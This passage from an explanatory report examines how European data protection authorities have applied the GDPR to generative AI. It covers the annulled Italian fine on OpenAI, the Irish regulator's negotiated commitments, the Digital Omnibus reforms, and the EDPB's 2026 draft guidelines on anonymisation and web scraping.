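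OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate", Newsday reported, and appealed. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the whole sum. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the entire decision.

The court held that the Garante lost the power to decide the case on 15 February 2024, when the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment. It therefore did not rule on the five grounds. The court accepted that the Garante was entitled to open formal proceedings three weeks earlier, but held that it should have handed the case to Ireland from 15 February. The Garante had sent Ireland only the part about ongoing infringements and kept the part about those it considered finished.

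Neither side could point to a rule in the GDPR for a company that moves during a case, so both relied on an older opinion of the Board, Opinion 8/2019. It states that a pending case goes to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists, and that the question "mainly" concerns infringements that continue over time. The Garante took this to exclude infringements that had ended. The judge read "mainly" as leaving room for them, and added that an authority's competence should not depend on first settling a disputed point about the merits. The judgment describes Opinion 8/2019 as soft law but an authoritative guide, and decided the case on it rather than on the Board's opinion about AI.

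*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that the ruling may leave no regulator able to act. Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's establishment there, but the conduct in question ended before that establishment existed. About a dozen regulators are investigating the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. Under the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all the pending cases by opening an EU office shortly before the first fine.

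The danger is real if Ireland cannot punish earlier conduct, but the court did not rule that it cannot. Under Opinion 8/2019, the new lead authority is expected to continue the case, which would make little sense if it had no power over earlier conduct. The critique is right that the point is unsettled and that the EU Court of Justice may need to decide it. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) noted that the Garante could still appeal, but no appeal has been reported.

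The Garante has continued to act against companies without an EU base. At the start of 2025 it restricted DeepSeek's use of Italian users' data (Garante, 2026). In April 2025 it fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million. A note on the published decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante, 2025), says that a court challenge is pending. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, €158,000. Radiocor's *AI* lists the grounds as poor notices, a late impact assessment, late appointment of an EU representative, and weak protection and age checks for minors. These grounds concern ordinary GDPR duties that do not depend on the 2024 opinion.

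### From ChatGPT to AI in general

In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek became popular, the Board widened its ChatGPT taskforce to cover AI enforcement. It also planned a quick response team for urgent cases. Talus said both would be crucial in coordinating the authorities and helping them with the complexities of AI.

The wider remit made sense, because DeepSeek put the authorities in the same position as ChatGPT had in 2023. But national decisions have been scarce. In March 2026, a writer for the Cross-Border Data Forum found that no authority besides the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. The writer recalled hearing a representative of another authority say, shortly after the Italian fine, that its decision on OpenAI was ready.

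### The expert report on language models

In April 2025 the Board also tried to give companies something more practical than the opinion by publishing *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations – Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The privacy and AI specialist Isabel Barberá wrote it for the Support Pool of Experts, through which the Board commissions outside work for national authorities. The views are Barberá's and do not necessarily reflect the Board's position. The EDPB's *Artificial intelligence* page lists the pool's projects separately from the Board's opinions.

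Barberá adapts ordinary risk management to language models. A company first maps how personal data moves through its system and identifies what could go wrong at each point. The data flows and risks depend on whether the company uses another company's model as a service, runs a ready-made model itself or builds its own. It then estimates the probability and severity of each risk on four-level scales and combines the two in a matrix. Next it decides whether to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept each risk. Finally, it assesses any remaining risk and keeps monitoring the system.

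One of the three worked cases is a chatbot that answers customers' queries. At a furniture shop, for example, a customer might type in a name and an order number. The software retrieves the order and sends it to the model with the question, the model writes a reply, and the shop stores the conversation. If the software retrieves the wrong record, the chatbot could show one customer another's address.

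To estimate the probability, the shop would consider how many people use the chatbot, how well it has performed in tests and whether similar systems have failed in this way. To estimate the severity, it would consider what the records contain and whether the harm can be undone. A leaked sofa order is a nuisance, but a leaked address could endanger someone hiding from a violent partner, so the shop should not rate the risk by its typical customer. It could then require a login, let the software retrieve only the logged-in customer's orders and leave addresses out of what the model receives. It would then rate the risk again and, if it was still too high, should not launch the chatbot.

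A method like this helps with the documentation the opinion demands. It can't supply a legal basis, and a chatbot with low ratings throughout may still run on a model whose developer had no right to use the training data. The ratings are also judgments, and a company eager to launch has a reason to set them low.

### Irish supervision

The DPC has done most of its AI work before products launch. On 25 September 2026 it described that work in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, which covers 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily bring their plans to the DPC, and its staff review them and recommend changes. The DPC compares this process to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. The review process is separate from the formal inquiries that can end in a fine.

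The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services over five years, according to its summary, *Data Protection Commission publishes AI Insights Report* (2026). The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and DeepSeek. Deputy Commissioner Cathal Ryan had said in May that AI made up 25% of the authority's contacts with companies, and that 79% of the AI contacts concerned generative AI, Linkomies reported in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

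Most engagements ended in recommendations. Transparency featured in 72% of cases, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Some companies had a reason to disclose little, because fraudsters could evade a detection system if they knew how it worked. But the DPC insisted that companies must inform people before processing starts, and that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to do so. The other main subject was legitimate interest as a basis for training. On this subject the DPC works from the 2024 opinion, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents the year's AI supervision as following from that opinion.

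LinkedIn's plan to train AI on its members' data is a typical case. The DPC got LinkedIn to improve its measures for excluding under-18s' data and to add filters for potentially sensitive content, including trade union material, on certain pages and groups. LinkedIn also had to provide fuller risk assessments and report back within five months of starting the training.

The DPC is judging its own work, and outsiders cannot check how much a company would have changed without the DPC's involvement. Still, the LinkedIn filters address sensitive data, which the Board left out of its opinion.

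AI agents then raised a harder problem. These programs carry out tasks for a user, and may need access to the user's email and messages to do so. On 4 December 2026 the DPC (2026) disclosed that several global technology companies had planned to train models on data from private messages that their agents or similar personalised tools had accessed. The companies committed not to do so after talks with the DPC, which did not name them.

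It called such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. The user may have agreed to give the agent access, but the people who wrote to the user have not. If a woman emails her brother about her divorce and he lets an agent sort his inbox, she probably doesn't know that the agent exists, and she can't use an opt-out in his settings.

The DPC was less definite about health and other special category data. Several companies promised not to train on it, and talks with others continue. The DPC requires such training to comply fully with the GDPR, which the law already required. The statement does not cite the 2024 opinion, but the opinion's balancing test would lead to the same result on private messages, since hardly anyone expects a private email to become training data.

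### Commitments or fines

Negotiation has the better record so far at changing what companies do. Meta's pause lasted almost a year, and its second plan had more safeguards than its first. The commitments on private messages came before training, whereas a fine would have come years after the models had been trained on them. The UK's data protection regulator also persuaded ten AI developers to change their data practices, according to Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

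Fines have fared poorly in court. The Italian case took three years from the first order to the annulment of the fine and produced no ruling on training. In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely upheld the findings of infringement, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

The case for fines is that a formal decision sets out facts and reasons that other companies can follow and a court can review. The Cross-Border Data Forum makes this point while crediting the DPC for its results. Nobody outside the talks knows which companies made the December commitments or exactly what they promised, so users cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A company that trained a model unlawfully also keeps what it gained if the only consequence is a promise about its future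 conduct.

Negotiated outcomes also bypass the Board, because an authority that accepts a commitment, unlike one that imposes a fine, does not have to submit a draft decision that the other authorities could dispute. The Board has therefore had no chance under Talus to turn its advice on AI training into a binding decision.

Companies have mostly given way when regulators were prepared to stop them from using the data. OpenAI added a privacy notice, an opt-out and age checks in 2023 because Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court to halt X's use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed within weeks to stop permanently. The Garante banned DeepSeek, which did not cooperate.

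These cases suggest that quick orders work better than slow fines or friendly talks. The DPC can impose penalties. It issued €530.77 million in fines in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Almost all of that was a single fine on TikTok over transfers of data to China. But the DPC has yet to show what happens to a company that breaks a commitment on AI training.

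## The Digital Omnibus and the draft guidelines of July 2026

On 19 November 2025, while the authorities were applying the GDPR to AI, the European Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, which consists of two proposals. One would amend the GDPR and several other data laws, and the other would amend the AI Act. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*, the Commission wants to improve competitiveness, reduce administration and give businesses more legal certainty. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029.

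Four of the changes matter most for AI models:

- Information would count as personal data only for an organisation that can itself identify the person concerned.
- A new Article 88c of the GDPR would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.
- A new exception would cover special category data that ends up in a training set or model despite efforts to keep it out.
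- The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would apply later, and some of its other duties would become lighter.

Developers already rely on legitimate interest, so Article 88c would mainly protect them against a court or authority that rejected this legal basis. According to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, the technology trade association CCIA called the package a welcome step but asked for "bolder action", while Max Schrems of noyb called it "the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years".

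### EDPS v SRB and the definition of personal data

The Commission based its new definition on the September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

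The EU Court of Justice held that coded comments are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it had a realistic way to identify the people who wrote them. The same file can therefore be personal data for the SRB and anonymous for Deloitte. The SRB still had to tell the commenters that their comments could go to Deloitte, because it could identify them when it collected the comments.

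The Commission's text went further, providing that information would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the people in it. A broker that sold coded location records to advertisers who could match them to customers could then argue that the GDPR does not apply to it. The Board draws the opposite conclusion from the judgment in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). If the broker is reasonably likely to pass the records to someone who may be able to identify people, the transfer involves personal data, and the records are indirectly personal for the broker too.

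### The two joint opinions

The Commission asked the Board and the EDPS for advice on both proposals. Their first joint opinion, of 20 January 2026, dealt with the AI Act. According to their announcement, the two bodies welcomed EU-level regulatory sandboxes but wanted data protection authorities to help supervise them. They also asked for a clear limit on the role of the Commission's AI Office, so that it would not overlap with the EDPS's supervision of EU institutions.

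The Commission wanted to let developers of any AI system use special category data to find and correct bias. The Board and the EDPS accepted this only where the bias could have sufficiently serious effects. They also wanted to keep the requirement that such use be strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported.

The Board and the EDPS opposed the Commission's plan to stop requiring developers to register certain AI systems in a public database. These systems fall into a listed high-risk category, but their developers consider them harmless. Without the requirement, the Board and the EDPS argued, companies would be tempted to avoid scrutiny by wrongly claiming that their systems were harmless. The two bodies also wanted companies to remain responsible for teaching their staff about AI, and asked for as little delay as possible to the high-risk rules.

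Talus said that "Data Protection Authorities must maintain a central role" where AI involves personal data and called for cooperation with the AI Office and market surveillance authorities. This asked for less than the Board had in July 2024, when it asked governments to appoint data protection authorities to enforce parts of the AI Act.

The second opinion, adopted on 10 February, covered the GDPR. In the announcement, *Digital Omnibus* (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), Talus urged lawmakers not to adopt the changes to the definition of personal data because "they risk significantly weakening individual data protection". This was the joint position, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, put it in similar terms. The table compares the main advice with the position that national governments later took in the Council of the EU, as Cornelißen describes it in *Daten-Omnibus*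 (2026).

| Commission proposal | Joint opinion, February 2026 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of personal data | Reject | Keeps the current definition, adds an article on pseudonymised data |
| Commission to decide when pseudonymised data is no longer personal | Reject | Asks the Board for guidance on pseudonymisation and anonymisation |
| Article on legitimate interest for AI | Unnecessary | Keeps it |
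| Exception for residual special category data | Amend: clearer scope, safeguards from development through use | Keeps it, with a duty to delete the data or block its output |
| Easier refusal of abusive access requests | Amend: a person's motive should not define abuse | Allows easier refusal of unfounded or excessive requests |
| Fewer data breach reports, with more time to file them | Welcome | Requires reports only for high risks, within 96 hours |
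| Automatic browser signals in place of many cookie banners | Welcome the aim | Removes them |

The Board and the EDPS also supported a common definition of scientific research and an exception for biometric checks that the user alone controls. They wanted clearer wording on automated decisions and on when companies may give people less information.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

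The EU published the changes to the AI Act as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and they took effect three days later.

Lawmakers followed the joint opinion most clearly on bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that they extended the use of special category data to all AI systems and models but restored the strict necessity test. They compromised on registration, where CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* describes simpler requirements for exempt systems. They also weakened the duty to teach staff about AI, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

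The advice on timing had less effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2027 and 2028 as the new deadlines for high-risk systems. However, lawmakers shortened the grace period for making AI-generated content recognisable from six months to three, giving developers until 2 December 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

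The GDPR changes are still a proposal. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. The two can negotiate a final text only after that.

The Board has largely prevailed so far on the definition of personal data. Under the Council's new article, pseudonymised data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it, but the GDPR applies again if that party passes the data to someone who can. This is much closer to the judgment than the Commission's text was. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, called the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026)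 welcomed an early version of the Council's text in March but still called for lawmakers to reject the whole proposal.

The main dispute is still over the AI article, now called Article 88 bis. The article refers to Article 6(1)(f), and Cornelißen points out that the balancing test in that provision still applies. noyb therefore goes too far when it argues that the article would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. But noyb is right that the safeguards in the Council's text add little. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas the Council's text refers to the ordinary right, which requires the person objecting to give reasons.

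The Board objected that the article is unnecessary because the 2024 opinion already accepts legitimate interest in some cases. But that opinion does not bind courts, and the Court of Justice has yet to rule on AI training. Legislation would establish that developers can, in principle, rely on legitimate interest. Courts might also read it as a sign that the developer should normally win the balancing test. Lawmakers could avoid this by stating that the article does not change the test.

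### The anonymisation draft

On 7 July 2026 the Board adopted two sets of draft guidelines, one on anonymisation and one on web scraping. The consultation closed on 30 October, and no final versions appear to have followed. The anonymisation guidelines are meant to update the 2014 advice of the Board's predecessor. In its 2024 opinion, the Board told authorities to use the latest guidance on anonymisation, so the final version will affect how they test AI models.

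Following *EDPS v SRB*, the Board asks for whom the data is supposed to be anonymous. In one of its examples, a hospital sends an independent research institute patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute can identify the patients. If the institute were only analysing the records on the hospital's instructions, the answer would depend on whether the hospital could identify them, so companies cannot avoid the GDPR by outsourcing.

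The Board then proposes three criteria:

- No Record Isolation: the data contains no combination of details that is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something about a particular person that could affect their rights or interests and does not follow from general knowledge.

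Data that meets all three is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to check whether the failure allows anyone to identify a person. The Board illustrates inference with two company reports. One lists the total annual pay of six engineers as €550,000, and the other lists the total for five of them as €480,000. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

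The draft guidelines have no separate chapter on AI models. They group models with data that represents correlations in the original information, and warn that a prompt containing some facts about a person can elicit new ones. A model fails the No Inference test if it reports a named goalkeeper's surgery because the club's web page was in the training data, whereas an answer that goalkeepers often injure their knees is general knowledge.

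To tell the two apart, the Board suggests comparing results with and without the person's records. For an AI model, that could mean retraining it without the club's page and asking the same question. This works for a small model but is hardly practical for a large one trained on data about millions of people, so developers would have to rely mainly on attack tests and statistical methods.

### Public weights and in-house models

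Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its numerical parameters), anyone can download the model. The Board assumes that anybody may be able to access public data, so the developer has to consider people with special knowledge, such as the goalkeeper's teammates, and people with special skills, such as investigative journalists.

It may also have to consider people who would use illegal means. The Board generally assumes that people obey the law, except where evidence shows a concrete risk that they will not. This answers the lawyers who had asked how an unlawful attack could count as a likely means of identification. A licence that forbids users to extract personal data helps only a little, because the Board does not treat a contractual ban like a legal one. Identification also becomes easier over time, partly because AI agents make it cheaper, and the developer cannot recall copies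 that others have downloaded.

If a developer keeps a model in-house and secures it well, far fewer people are likely to get access to it. The developer should still allow for leaks and hackers, but it may be able to show that nobody likely to get the model could identify anyone. If it also keeps the training data, however, it can check the model's output against the originals, so the model may be personal data for the developer but anonymous for a customer.

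A chatbot open to the public falls in between. Outsiders cannot analyse its weights, but they can send as many queries as the service allows, so it must still pass the 2024 opinion's test on queries.

This approach should help most with specialised models trained on coded records. Deloitte could not identify the authors because it saw only codes. By contrast, someone who asks a general chatbot about the goalkeeper gets a name and a diagnosis in the same sentence. The draft is therefore unlikely to change the strict result of the 2024 opinion for many general chatbots.

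### The scraping draft

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) give developers more definite answers. They apply to private companies that scrape other organisations' websites to train generative AI, or train on a dataset someone else has scraped. They do not cover a company's use of its own data, so they would not have settled the dispute over Meta's training on its users' posts.

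The Board considers consent most probably unsuitable as a legal basis, and publishing something online is not consent to scraping. That leaves legitimate interest, which the Board again accepts if the company passes the three-step test. On necessity, it says that narrow collection criteria may be crucial, rather than scraping a wide part of the internet. Many developers of general models have scraped widely.

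Unlike the 2024 opinion, the draft includes examples with an outcome. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no further safeguards, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company building a text generator can generally pass the balancing test if it:

- uses only freely accessible content that the people concerned have manifestly made public themselves;
- leaves out content whose copyright holders have objected;
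- limits memorisation and harmful output;
- helps people exercise their rights;
- names its sources in a public privacy policy.

The first condition is very hard to meet at scale. It would exclude the football club's report about its goalkeeper, most news articles, and any post about somebody else. A general scrape contains all of these, and software cannot reliably tell who first made a fact public. The example shows what a very careful developer could do but does not settle the usual case.

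Companies must also tell people about the scraping. The Board warns companies that scrape for purposes other than research or archiving not to rely routinely on the exemption from notifying each person. It accepts a public notice for 20-year-old posts by thousands or millions of people if the posts contain no direct identifiers. It requires individual notice when the company holds the names and email addresses of a closed group of 5,000 recent users. A large scrape of recent pages with many names but few addresses falls between these two cases.

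A public notice must identify the sources and describe the crawler, the program that collects the pages. If a complete list of sources would take disproportionate effort, the company should list as many as it can and explain what is missing. Developers have commercial reasons to dislike this because the list would help competitors. But without the list, people whose forum posts are in a training set have little chance of finding out.

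### From mitigating measure to minimum standard

The 2024 opinion listed respecting a website's robots.txt file as one possible mitigating measure. The July draft places it under data minimisation, the duty to collect only necessary data. Under the draft, before scraping, a company "should" exclude sites that clearly oppose it through robots.txt, similar files or tests that only humans can pass.

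Complying with a legal duty does not count as mitigation, so a company would now get no extra credit for respecting robots.txt. A company that ignored the file would have to explain why it was not breaching a basic principle of the GDPR.

The reasoning is open to criticism because a robots.txt file is a poor guide to which personal data a developer needs. A publisher may block scrapers to protect its income, and a forum full of private confessions may have no such file. The rule fits better with the Board's other point, that users of a site that prohibits scraping cannot reasonably expect their data to end up in a training set. Still, the rule is easy to follow and easy for an authority to check, unlike most of the others.

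### Incidental special category data

The draft also takes up the largest gap in the 2024 opinion, special category data. The Board now says that the search engine judgment *GC and Others* can be relevant to AI training, but only where all of these conditions hold:

- The processing is relevantly similar to that of a search engine.
- The company did not intend to collect the sensitive data.
- It could not readily tell what the data would contain, and so could not prevent the collection.
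- It takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to stop the data from spreading.

The measures require the company to filter before scraping, delete special category data as soon as it finds any, test whether data can be extracted from the model, and monitor the model's output. The company must also delete data when a person plausibly indicates that it is sensitive.

The Cologne court had read the same judgment more generously in the Meta case, requiring action on posts about other people only after a removal request. The draft requires companies to do much of the work before any request, which protects people who never learn about the scraping. The first condition is the weak point, because developers use web text quite differently from search engines, and the Board leaves it to each company to show that its processing is similar enough. The exception in the Omnibus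 would remove this uncertainty. The Council's version also requires companies to delete sensitive data they find or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

### Simpler rules and consistent enforcement

In 2026 Talus presented simplification as something the authorities could partly achieve themselves. She attended as a guest when Germany's federal and state data protection authorities met in Bad Herrenalb from 24 to 26 November. According to the conference's press release (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026), she described the Helsinki process, through which the Board aims to explain the law more simply, support organisations early and enforce more effectively. She said that guidelines must be practical to follow and that authorities must be able to enforce them effectively. She added that public consultations help the Board make its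 guidance more practical.

The scraping draft partly meets that standard. An authority can check whether a company respected robots.txt or published a list of sources, but would find it much harder to check whether a scraper resembles a search engine. Consistency is a particular concern in Germany, where Hamburg's authority had taken its own position on whether language models contain personal data.

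The Board and the Commission have also been preparing joint guidelines on how companies can comply with the GDPR and the AI Act together. They have already published a draft of similar guidelines on the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have published one on the AI Act. They will have to take account of the July changes to the AI Act and possible changes to the GDPR in 2027.
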